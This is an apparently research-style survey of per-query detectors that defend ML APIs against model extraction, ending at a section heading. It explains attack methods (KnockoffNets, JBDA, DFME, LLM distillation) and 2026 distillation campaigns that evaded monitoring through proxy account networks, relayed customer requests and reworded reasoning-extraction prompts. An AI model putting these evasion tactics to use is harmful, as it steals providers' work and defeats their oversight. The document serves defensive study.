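# Per-query detectors for model extraction and their dependence on known attack data

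## What a per-query extraction detector has to decide

Companies often sell access to machine-learning models, such as image classifiers and chatbots, through an API, which takes a customer's input and returns the model's output while the model stays on the company's servers. Customers can't see the model's parameters, but each answer reveals a little of what the model has learned, and a customer who collects enough answers can train another model on them. This is model extraction, which some authors call model stealing, or illicit distillation when the copied model is a language model. The provider's model is the target model, and the attacker's copy is the clone model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack by its aim of replicating the target model's behavior. The clone must give similar answers, but it need not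 have the same architecture or parameters.

Cloning a model appeals to attackers because they avoid much of what the provider paid for training data, expert labels and computation. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API made for as little as $30.

One defence against model extraction is a per-query detector, which scores each incoming query separately and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Providers commonly train it on a known attack set, which consists of queries they have already labelled malicious. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that such a detector is reliable when attack queries are so hard to collect that the set is small and narrow. Judging this objection requires knowing what attack queries look like and which errors matter.

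### How an attacker copies a model

The attacker first chooses inputs x₁, …, x_B, where B is the query budget, then sends each one to the target model F and stores the pair (xᵢ, F(xᵢ)). Next, the attacker trains the clone on these pairs with ordinary supervised learning, using the target model's outputs as labels. Last, the attacker compares the clone with the target model on held-out examples. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, use the same four stages for language models. Only the first two stages leave a trace at the provider, so a detector that uses only queries cannot observe the clone or its training.

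Providers can give attackers less to learn from by making the answers less informative. For example, an image classifier can return only the winning class (a hard label) instead of a probability for every class (a soft label). But in experiments by Mei and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an attack restricted to hard labels still produced a clone with 89.01% accuracy, compared with 94.27% for the target model.

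Success in the comparison stage can mean capability, which is how well the clone performs the task, or fidelity, which is how closely its answers resemble the target's. Liu, Zhao and colleagues extracted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one with 1,000 queries. Two of their attacks reached almost the same average accuracy, 61.10% and 61.05%, but very different similarity to the target's wording, 0.337 and 0.073 (higher means closer). The first attack trained on full answers, and the second kept only the extracted solutions. The first attack's accuracy was 60.70% with 100 queries and 60.54% with 10,000, so the smaller model probably had much of that skill from the start.

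### What attack queries look like

*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts extraction attacks on image classifiers into three families by how they produce queries, each with a standard representative.

Orekondy and colleagues, who developed the KnockoffNets attack, found that random images from a different distribution than the target's training data were enough to train a well-performing clone. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes an attacker who samples from ImageNet, a large public photo collection, without knowing what the API is for or what its output classes mean. In a refined version, the attacker learns from earlier queries which kinds of image are most useful and favours those. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses KnockoffNets as one of its two test attacks. Each KnockoffNets query is a normal photograph, so the only sign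 of an attack may be the photograph's subject, such as a kitchen sent to a flower classifier.

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, or JBDA, starts from a few genuine examples of the kind the target model was built for. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced it. The attacker trains a rough clone on the target's answers to these seeds, and then computes how the clone's output changes with each pixel (the table of these derivatives is the Jacobian). For a seed x with label y, the new query is

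x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_clone,y(x) / ∂x),

that is, the old image with every pixel moved a small step λ up or down, whichever raises the clone's output for that label. The target model labels the new images, the attacker retrains, and the cycle repeats. Xie and colleagues used 200 seeds and a step of 0.1 in their tests. Such queries probe the region where the target model switches from one class to another, and they differ from genuine inputs only by a faint perturbation. Mei and colleagues leave JBDA out of their cloning experiments because its clones are much less accurate than those of other attacks. Its original purpose was to help craft adversarial examples, images altered so as to fool the target model.

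An attacker who has no images can generate them. In data-free model extraction (DFME), a second network produces synthetic inputs and learns to find those on which the target and the clone disagree, while the clone learns to match the target. The attacker cannot compute derivatives through a model hidden behind an API, so it has to estimate them from the answers to many slightly different queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says DFME takes millions of queries, compared with thousands for KnockoffNets. Mei and colleagues give 20 million for DFME and 6 million for KnockoffNets, although the image sets in their own KnockoffNets experiments hold between 15,620 and 60,000 pictures. The number of queries matters to a defender because it determines how much training data the attacker keeps when a detector misses, say, one attack query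 in ten.

Attacks on language models have no such visible signature. Liu, Zhao and colleagues built a pool of 100,000 extraction queries, taking 80% from a published log of real users' conversations with chatbots and the rest from public question sets on mathematics, science and common sense. Four of their six attacks send prompts from this pool unchanged, and a fifth wraps them in templates. The sixth, QEDKS, generates its own queries, which form a more recognisable pattern. From three seed questions, it produced 498 templated queries and 499 follow-ups to the target's answers.

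### Scoring a single query

Xie and colleagues state the decision formally. The detector computes a number S(x) from the query x and compares it with a threshold λ:

flag x if S(x) > λ, otherwise answer normally.

S(x) can be the output of a classifier trained on known attack queries, or a measure of how unusual the query is, such as the target model's low confidence. A query unlike the target's training data is called out-of-distribution. Much of the work on images treats "out of distribution" as a proxy for "malicious", although Mei and colleagues point out that some legitimate customers send images further from the training data than an attacker's. For example, a digit classifier trained on one collection of handwriting will receive legitimate scans from other sources.

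The performance of any score S is also limited by how much attackers' queries differ from benign users' queries. Let p_a(x) be the probability that an attacker sends query x, and p_b(x) the probability that a benign user does. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible score is the ratio p_a(x) / p_b(x), or any score that ranks queries in the same order. If the ratio is the same for all queries, every rule flags attackers and benign users at equal rates. Malice depends on what the sender will do with the answer, and a prompt copied from a real user's conversation contains no evidence of that. More training data can bring S closer to the ideal ratio but cannot make the ratio more informative.

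Unlike a per-query detector, a group-level detector returns one verdict for a batch T of queries, which may come from one account, several accounts or a stretch of traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, model T as a draw from the mixture (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a, where P_b and P_a are the benign and attack distributions and ρ is the attacker's share of the batch. The task is to flag as many batches with ρ > 0 as possible while flagging at most a fraction α of the purely benign ones. A batch may contain evidence of an attack even when each query in it is plausible, because the queries can be implausible as a collection.

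One reason to judge each query separately is that it requires no record of past queries. This is a small advantage, at least over detectors with a short memory. Mei and colleagues calculate that storing compact features of an account's last 64 queries takes 64 kilobytes. A better reason is that a per-query verdict can arrive before the answer leaves the server. The main experiments of Liu, Guo and Dong use batches of 1,500 queries, and a provider that waits for a batch to fill has by then answered nearly all of them. Mei and colleagues avoid the wait by re-scoring a short sliding window at each new query. However, they fill a new account's window with the target's own training examples, which protects new customers but also dilutes an attacker's first queries.

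The strongest argument for per-query detection is that a query's score doesn't depend on who sends it. Xie and colleagues object to account-level detection because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, so that no single account's history looks suspicious. Mei and colleagues concede that their own method has this weakness, but reply that evading a window of 64 queries or fewer would take thousands of accounts, each with its own cost.

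### What follows a flag

The simplest response is to refuse to answer. Xie and colleagues test this and a milder alternative, proof of work, in which the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before receiving the answer, with harder puzzles for higher scores. A third option is to give false answers. When the detector of Mei and colleagues raises a flag, the service returns a random label, which the attacker then trains on. On CIFAR-10 this cut the accuracy of a KnockoffNets clone from 87.11% to 12.42%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the target model's test accuracy stayed at 94.27%. That detector judges windows of queries from one account, so these results show what false answers can do once detection works well, but provide little evidence of how often a per-query detector would work that well.

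How many mistaken flags a provider can tolerate depends on how it responds to a flag. One response is to return false answers, which must be badly wrong to work. A provider without a detector has to distort everyone's answers, so it can distort them only slightly. If the most probable class stays the same, the attacker can ignore the probabilities, use the class alone and lose almost nothing. A provider with a detector can return the wrong class for flagged queries, but a benign customer flagged by mistake also gets the wrong class and has no way of noticing. With a refusal, the customer at least knows that the query failed. Proof of work takes an innocent customer's time and electricity but still delivers a correct result. Where flags go to human analysts, as Liu, Guo and Dong stress, a high volume of false alarms exhausts the analysts who are supposed to act on the true ones.

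### Counting the errors

To see how researchers measure this, suppose a detector has scored ten queries, five from an attacker and five from benign users.

| Query | Score | True source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | malicious |
| 2 | 0.90 | malicious |
| 3 | 0.85 | malicious |
| 4 | 0.70 | benign |
| 5 | 0.60 | malicious |
| 6 | 0.50 | benign |
| 7 | 0.40 | benign |
| 8 | 0.35 | malicious |
| 9 | 0.20 | benign |
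| 10 | 0.10 | benign |

With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags queries 1 to 5. These include four of the five malicious queries and one of the five benign ones, so the true positive rate (the share of malicious queries flagged) is 80% and the false positive rate (the share of benign queries flagged) is 20%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious query scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random scoring gives 50%. The table's five malicious and five benign queries form 25 pairs. Queries 1, 2 and 3 each outscore all five benign queries, query 5 outscores four and query 8 outscores two, so the malicious query scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%.

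FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of malicious queries. With only five malicious queries, reaching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold has to fall below 0.35. Queries 4, 6 and 7 then trigger false alarms, and FPR95 is 60%. A detector whose AUROC looks respectable can therefore still flag most benign queries if the provider insists on catching nearly every attack query.

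The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class a paper counts as "positive". Mei and colleagues count benign queries as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of malicious queries that slip through when the detector lets 95% of benign ones pass. In the table, letting all five benign queries pass requires a threshold of at least 0.70. Queries 5 and 8 then escape detection, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 40% instead of 60%. The 4.78% that Mei and colleagues report for their hardest pairing of image sets is therefore a rate of missed attacks at a fixed rate of flagged benign queries. It is not comparable with the FPR95 values of Xie and colleagues, who count malicious queries as positive. Swapping the classes does not change AUROC, provided that the direction of the score is also reversed.

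Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AUPR reflects how rare attacks are in real traffic. It averages precision, the share of flagged queries that are malicious, over the range of thresholds. When Xie and colleagues reduced the malicious share of their CIFAR-10 test queries from 50% to 1%, AUROC fell only from 89.39% to 86.91%, but AUPR fell from 94.23% to 50.91%. The detector ranked queries about as well as before, but a much larger share of the queries it flagged came from innocent customers.

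For language models, the ranking itself is in doubt. Liu, Guo and Dong applied two existing detectors of unusual text to individual extraction queries and measured AUROCs of 49.5% and 70.1%, the first no better than chance. Both detectors are trained only on normal text, so the result is evidence against unusualness as a signal. It does not show how well a detector trained on labelled attack queries would do.

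## Collecting known malicious queries and what they cost

Mei and colleagues say that known attack sets are narrow because malicious queries are costly to collect, but they give no figure. The cost depends on where the queries come from. A provider can run published attacks against its own model, substitute public data that is merely unusual, have a language model write imitations, or label the traffic of attackers it has caught. Labelling caught traffic is probably the most laborious option, and it is the only one that yields queries real attackers sent.

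### Running published attacks

A provider that attacks its own model can label the queries without extra work, because it knows which ones it sent. Often it doesn't need to run the model at all. A detector that reads only queries doesn't use the model's answers, so if an attacker would work through a fixed pool of photographs or prompts, the provider can just copy the pool. The photographs that KnockoffNets uses and the 100,000 prompts in Liu, Zhao and colleagues' pool are public, so collecting either set takes little more than a download.

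Collecting queries takes more resources when an attack chooses each one based on earlier answers, because the provider has to run the whole loop. For JBDA and DFME, it also has to train a clone along the way. DFME is the extreme case, at 20 million queries per run according to Mei and colleagues, which is 200 times the number of prompts in that pool. They don't report how much computing time or money a run takes.

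Attacks that researchers simulate themselves tend to resemble research papers more than the work of real attackers. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated campaigns against a chatbot by dividing about 1,640 prompts a week among 50 accounts. The prompts came from public training collections such as MetaMathQA (generated mathematics problems) and Magicoder (generated programming tasks). Khilar's monitor, which looks for groups of accounts with jointly unusual topics, caught most of the mathematics campaigns. It also raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks when simulated harmless customers ran a standard mathematics test through three or ten accounts, because it was detecting a shift in topic. A per-query detector trained on the same prompts would have even less information, since a textbook problem reads the same whether the sender wants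 to copy the model or evaluate it.

Simulated attackers are also simpler than real ones. *DistillGuard* (2026), a test of defences for language models, assumes a "naive attacker" who sends each prompt once and trains on the answers as received. It leaves query detection for future work. Khilar studies attackers who disguise their prompts as ordinary conversation, but acknowledges that the campaigns companies reported in 2026 were of other kinds.

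### Public data in place of attack queries

Auxiliary outliers are public data unlike the target model's training data. A provider uses them to train the detector, as examples of suspicious input. They need no attacker and no labelling, so the objection that malicious queries are expensive to collect applies only to detectors that need captured attack traffic. Mei and colleagues' comparison of existing defences does not separate the two kinds of data. It has a single column for "malicious/OOD data" (OOD means out-of-distribution), which they tick for three detectors, AM, EDM and CIP.

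The objection about coverage still applies. Public photographs should be a good substitute for KnockoffNets queries, which are also public photographs, but a poor one for JBDA queries, which are genuine inputs with slight changes. Training on public photographs also makes the detector more likely to flag legitimate customers who send unusual images. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is hard even to define an outlier, because an attacker can copy prompts from a log of ordinary conversations.

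### Imitations written by a language model

A provider can also use a language model to write attack queries. The best evidence on the quality of such imitations comes from an experiment in which Khilar took the attacker's side and tried to produce prompts that teach a clone mathematics but read like messages from ordinary users. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrote school-level problems in the style of messages from WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT. A classifier still distinguished the rewrites from real messages with an AUROC of 97–98%, and only 7.9% of them passed as user-like. After Khilar resampled the rewrites to match real messages as closely as possible, the effective sample was 151 distinct prompts.

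A defender loses little by discarding twelve drafts in thirteen. Keeping them is more dangerous, because a detector trained on unfiltered imitations can score very well by recognising the style of the model that wrote them, which a real attacker's prompts may not share. Testing the detector on more imitations won't expose the problem, because they have the same style. A stronger model than Khilar's would presumably have a less recognisable style, though how much less is unknown.

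Imitating malicious queries works better when attackers generate their prompts from templates, as QEDKS does, because a provider can run the same procedure. If it has captured one template from a real campaign, it can have a model write ten thousand variations for the cost of running its own hardware. This gives the provider many more examples, but their coverage still depends on which templates it has already seen.

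### The campaigns of 2026

The most detailed public account of extraction traffic and the attackers behind it begins with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of extracting the capabilities of its Claude models to train their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The attributions are Anthropic's own, and the company used the case to argue for export controls on chips.

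Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fake accounts and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' queries with requests from unrelated customers.

The labs targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, which were Claude's strongest abilities. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could be used to train another model. Many prompts revealed less about their purpose. Anthropic's example, which is similar to prompts it saw at scale, casts Claude as "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks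 for insights grounded in real data. A company might send the same prompt for ordinary work. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic found the volume, structure and focus of the prompts unusual, but it identified who was behind them from IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the lab. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the campaign's timing against the company's published product plans. A per-query detector trained on the resulting labels therefore has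 to predict from the text alone what investigators concluded from far more information.

Neither Anthropic nor Google publishes how many hours its analysts spent or what its investigation cost. Google's case was smaller, and its Threat Intelligence Group described it in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), eleven days before Anthropic described its own. Attackers sent Google's Gemini model over 100,000 prompts designed to expose the full reasoning that Gemini normally shows only in summary. One instruction required the language of the "thinking content" to match the user's main language. An odd, repeated instruction like this is about the best material available for a per-query detector. From the breadth of the questions, Google inferred that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but it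 doesn't say how many prompts Gemini had answered by then or how many innocent ones the systems flagged.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including the three it had already named. For five of them it gives the volume of traffic it observed:

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What the queries contained |
|---|---|---|---|
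| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | tasks with a fixed instruction to write out the reasoning |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | in part, its customers' requests, forwarded to Claude |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | in part, its customers' requests from coding tools |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | largely captured reasoning, sent back for cleaning |
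| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | stored conversations of its own users |

Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, resembles the Google case. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, all with the same added prompt.

Moonshot instead silently passed requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model. The customers received Claude's answers, and in some cases Moonshot got training data from the exchanges. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. The customers had written these requests for ordinary purposes. SenseTime, another of the seven labs, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The queries in those transcripts were genuine when they reached Anthropic's servers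 and became part of an extraction only when somebody sold them.

Khilar argues that a monitor limited to queries cannot separate a relay from real users if the two kinds of traffic have the same distribution. The distributions may differ, because a lab might forward only the requests it considers valuable. DeepSeek did pick out requests that came through coding tools such as Claude Code. But paying customers use the same tools, so a detector that learned this preference would flag them too. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

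On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on large-scale extraction by Chinese companies. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), and say the activity began by late 2024. They describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and intermediaries that obscure request metadata. Obscuring metadata threatens the supply of labels, because Anthropic identified the senders mainly through metadata.

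### How good the labels are

Labels from real incidents arrive late. The agencies trace DeepSeek's campaigns back to late 2024, and Anthropic's first disclosure came in February 2026. Neither says when a provider noticed each campaign, so the true delay is unknown. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which Anthropic says gave it an unprecedented view of a campaign's whole life cycle. Even then, most of the campaign's 13 million exchanges presumably happened before anyone could label them.

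The labels are also impure. When a proxy mixes a lab's queries with those of other customers and the provider labels whole accounts, some benign queries end up in the malicious set. Call their share η. If those customers write like everyone else, the queries labelled malicious follow the mixture (1 − η)p_a + ηp_b, where p_a and p_b are again the attack and benign distributions. The ratio that the detector learns to estimate becomes

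[(1 − η)p_a(x) + ηp_b(x)] / p_b(x) = (1 − η) · p_a(x)/p_b(x) + η.

As long as η is below 1, this increases with the ideal ratio p_a(x)/p_b(x). The best possible ranking of queries is therefore unchanged, and a detector can still learn it from contaminated labels, although it needs more labels to do so.

Mislabelled queries distort measurement more. Suppose a detector catches 90% of true attack queries and flags 1% of benign ones, and 30% of the test queries labelled malicious are really benign. The measured true positive rate is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 1% = 63.3%. An engineer who lowers the threshold to raise the measured rate to 90% will flag far more customers, even though the detector already caught 90% of true attack queries.

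Many of a proxy's customers use it because they live where Anthropic offers no service, so their language and interests will differ from those of the average customer. A detector trained on labels from proxy traffic may learn to flag, for example, Chinese-language programming questions regardless of their source. More data of the same kind would only reinforce this pattern.

The correct label for a query sometimes depends on whether the customer's contract allows distillation, so the same prompt can be legitimate or theft. As Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, developers authorise some customers to distil their models, for instance to adapt one to a specialised field, and Google sells tools for this.

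A training set drawn at random from the malicious queries in either the February case or the September figures would consist mostly of one company's prompts. MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of the February exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, while Alibaba alone accounts for about 80% in September. A provider can correct for this by taking equal numbers from each campaign, but it can't sample from campaigns it never found. Queries from those campaigns can also end up in the training data labeled as benign, because providers usually take their benign examples from ordinary traffic, which includes undiscovered attack queries. For an attack family that nobody has caught, every example in the training data therefore has the wrong label.

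Mei and colleagues' complaint concerns both scale and coverage. Scale is no longer a constraint for a provider as large as Anthropic, which has observed well over 150 million exchanges that it attributes to extraction. Coverage is still limited, because those exchanges come from seven organisations, all in one country, whereas Google reports extraction attempts by companies and researchers around the world. A small provider that has never caught an attacker has no incident labels.

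Finally, the labels become outdated. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows how quickly an attacker can react, although the redirected prompts may have read much like the old ones. Anthropic's September report gives clearer evidence that attackers change their wording. One lab sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to draw out Claude's reasoning, and built a larger attack from the few that worked. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. A detector trained on more direct requests for the reasoning would have had no example of such a request.

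Providers also make their attack data go out of date faster, because each new safeguard makes some old attack queries pointless. Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable because its safeguards were too strong, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American model. The benign training data goes out of date as well. In Khilar's experiments on WildChat, alarm thresholds were set on early weeks to fire in 1% of attack-free weeks, but they fired in 12% of later attack-free weeks.

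### What labs share

Attackers who move between providers leave each one with a partial record, so providers have good reason to pool what they know. The main channel in the United States is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to detect extraction.

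No public description of the arrangement mentions exchanging the attack queries themselves. The Frontier Model Forum lists threat actors, attack vectors and "cyber-threat indicators" as examples of threats. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) count as vulnerabilities, so a trick for exposing hidden reasoning could probably be shared under that heading. The data-analyst prompt doesn't fit well as either a threat or a vulnerability. Anthropic says it passes "technical indicators" to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. It doesn't define the term for extraction campaigns, but the indicators it published for a dating-app fraud described in the same September report were web domains, a network address and the names of apps. Google gives the public only what it calls "a broad view".

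Privacy and unclear antitrust rules are reasons to hold the queries back. The requests that Chinese labs relayed or replayed contained names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords belonging to people who never knew Claude was involved, and passing them to a competitor would expose those people again. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, an article on a minor news site, cites unnamed sources who say the companies are unsure how much antitrust guidance allows them to share. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that going further will require more explicit government oversight.

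The US agencies want sharing to extend to cloud platforms and to intermediaries that bundle access to many models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies don't say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

Account indicators can still help someone build a detector. They contain no text to train on, but a lab that receives a list of suspicious network addresses can search its own logs for them and label the queries it finds, which spares it much of the work of identifying suspicious traffic itself. One list may expose several attackers, since some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The proxy problem affects these labels too, because everyone who used a listed address gets the same label. The method helps only providers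 that receive the list and keep logs. Others have only the query wordings that Anthropic and Google have published.

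## Training a detector on known malicious queries

The plainest detector a provider can build from labelled queries is a binary classifier. It needs a list of numbers φ(x), called features, to describe each query. These can be the activations in a late layer of the target model or the output of some other pretrained network. Logistic regression then turns the features into a score between 0 and 1,

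s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ(x) + b)),

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimise the cross-entropy loss

−(1/n) Σᵢ [tᵢ log s(xᵢ) + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − s(xᵢ))],

where tᵢ is 1 if query i is malicious and 0 if it is benign. Confident mistakes cost the most. A malicious query that scores 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, while one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6.

Cross-entropy suits the task because minimising it leads to the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose the training set has n_a malicious and n_b benign queries. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the score that minimises the loss satisfies

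s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = (n_a / n_b) · p_a(x) / p_b(x).

The classifier therefore ranks queries by the ratio p_a(x)/p_b(x) without modeling either distribution separately. The factor n_a/n_b doesn't affect the ranking, but it changes what a given score means. With 15 malicious training queries for every benign one, benign customers are 15 times as likely as attackers to send a query that scores 0.5.

### Photographs as attack queries

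*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* tested this design against KnockoffNets in 2019. The detector was trained with 90,000 ImageNet photographs as malicious examples and the target model's own training images as benign ones. The simulated attacker then sent either 10,000 other ImageNet photographs or 20,000 from OpenImages, a different public collection.

The best version trained only a logistic regression on features from ResNet-101, a large network pretrained on ImageNet. When protecting a model that recognises bird species, it caught 93% of the ImageNet attack queries and flagged 7% of benign ones. An 18-layer network trained from scratch caught 86% and flagged 17%. Because the ResNet-101 features are fixed, the provider can compute them once and then fit the regression in minutes on an ordinary processor.

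The results depended heavily on what the target model was for:

| Target model's task | Attack queries flagged | Benign queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Caltech-256 (varied objects) | 63% | 44% |

The detector is useless for the Caltech model. About 42% of the Caltech class names also appear in ImageNet, so the malicious and benign training images often show the same things. OpenImages queries gave almost identical rates for all five models. An attacker can create the same overlap between malicious and benign images for any target model by collecting photographs of the right subject, and *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* predicts that the detector would do no better than chance in that case.

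If the provider flags every attack query and answers with shuffled probabilities, the accuracy of the traffic-sign clone falls from 94.8% to 18.8%.

The same experiments included a simpler test that needs no malicious examples and checks whether the target model is confident about the query. With its false positive rate set to the classifier's 4% on CIFAR-10, the confidence test caught only 28% of the ImageNet queries. Much of the later work tries to improve on this test.

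### Low confidence as the alarm

An image classifier's last step is the softmax, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities that sum to 1. The confidence test takes the largest of these probabilities, y_max, and flags the query if y_max is at or below a threshold τ. This is a per-query detector with S(x) = 1 − y_max. Its weakness is that networks are often confident about images that belong to none of their classes.

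Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, reduce this overconfidence by retraining the target model with outlier exposure, a technique that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018. The training loss becomes

E[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E[L(f(x′), U)],

where L is cross-entropy, (x, y) is a labelled training image, x′ is an auxiliary outlier, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The part with x keeps the model accurate at its own task. The part with x′ penalises any preference among the classes when the image is an outlier, and λ sets how much this counts.

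Suppose a classifier has four flower classes, the threshold is 0.60, and an attacker sends a photograph of a kitchen. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Query | Daisy | Rose | Tulip | Iris | y_max | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, ordinary training | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.78 | answer |
| Kitchen, after outlier exposure | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.34 | flag |
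| Customer's blurred rose, after outlier exposure | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.57 | flag |

The ordinary model classifies the kitchen as a daisy and answers the query. If the auxiliary outliers included similar rooms, outlier exposure has trained the model to spread its probabilities more evenly across the four classes. The outlier part of the loss, −¼ Σ log yᵢ, falls from 2.10 to 1.42 for this image, close to its minimum of log 4 ≈ 1.39. The drawback is that an innocent customer's blurred rose triggers a false alarm, because the model still ranks "rose" first but by too small a margin.

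A second network, the misinformation model f̂, gives false answers to flagged queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi train it on the same labelled images as the target model, but with a reverse cross-entropy loss, −log(1 − f̂_y(x)), where f̂_y(x) is the probability it gives to the correct class. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 90% and 0.05 when it is 5%, so f̂ learns to avoid the right answer. This training uses neither outliers nor attack queries.

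The service blends the two models' answers:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ))).

Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the switch almost abrupt. With τ at 0.60, a query with a y_max of 0.605 gets an answer that is 99.3% genuine, and one with a y_max of 0.595 gets an answer that is 99.3% false. The blurred rose, at 0.57, gets an almost entirely false answer.

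Raising τ flags more queries, both malicious and benign. Kariyappa and Qureshi write that lowering τ catches more outliers, which contradicts their formula.

An attacker could also try to filter out the false answers by training only on confident ones, because genuine answers always have a confidence above τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest countering this by smoothing the genuine probabilities or sharpening the false ones until the two look alike. They add that the attacker would still need many more queries, because few get a genuine answer.

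None of the training data came from an attack. The outliers were handwritten Japanese characters for the digit and clothing classifiers, ImageNet images for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and photographs of indoor scenes for a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. The KnockoffNets attacks used other datasets. For example, they queried the digit classifier with handwritten Latin letters and the CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

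The most striking result was on the flower model, where the KnockoffNets clone reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts every customer's answers. In both cases the target model's accuracy was about 91%, down from 98.2% without any defence. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report reductions in clone accuracy of up to 40% while lowering accuracy for benign users by less than 0.5%, which is closer to what a business would accept. Against JBDA, the advantage over Prediction Poisoning shrank when the attacker trained on only the top predicted class instead of the probabilities.

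A successor from 2025 combines several measures of doubt. Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, score a query by

U(x) = w₁(1 − y_max) + w₂H(x) + w₃(1 − M(x)) + w₄σ(x),

where H is the entropy of the class probabilities (how evenly they are spread), M is the gap between the two most probable classes, and σ is a separate estimate of uncertainty. One way to obtain σ is to run the network several times with random parts switched off and see how much the answer varies. They choose the weights on validation data and make the answers noisier as the score rises.

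In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, the detector's accuracy exceeded that of Adaptive Misinformation's detector by 3 to 15 percentage points. Against KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10, for instance, it was 88.85%, compared with 84.55%. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the new score, because they also monitor how often queries arrive and how much they vary, and report only the combined result. The score probably contains less new information than its four parts suggest, because y_max, H and M all derive from the same probabilities. If the model confidently classifies an image of a kitchen as a daisy, for example, all three values look normal.

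### Models that disagree on outliers

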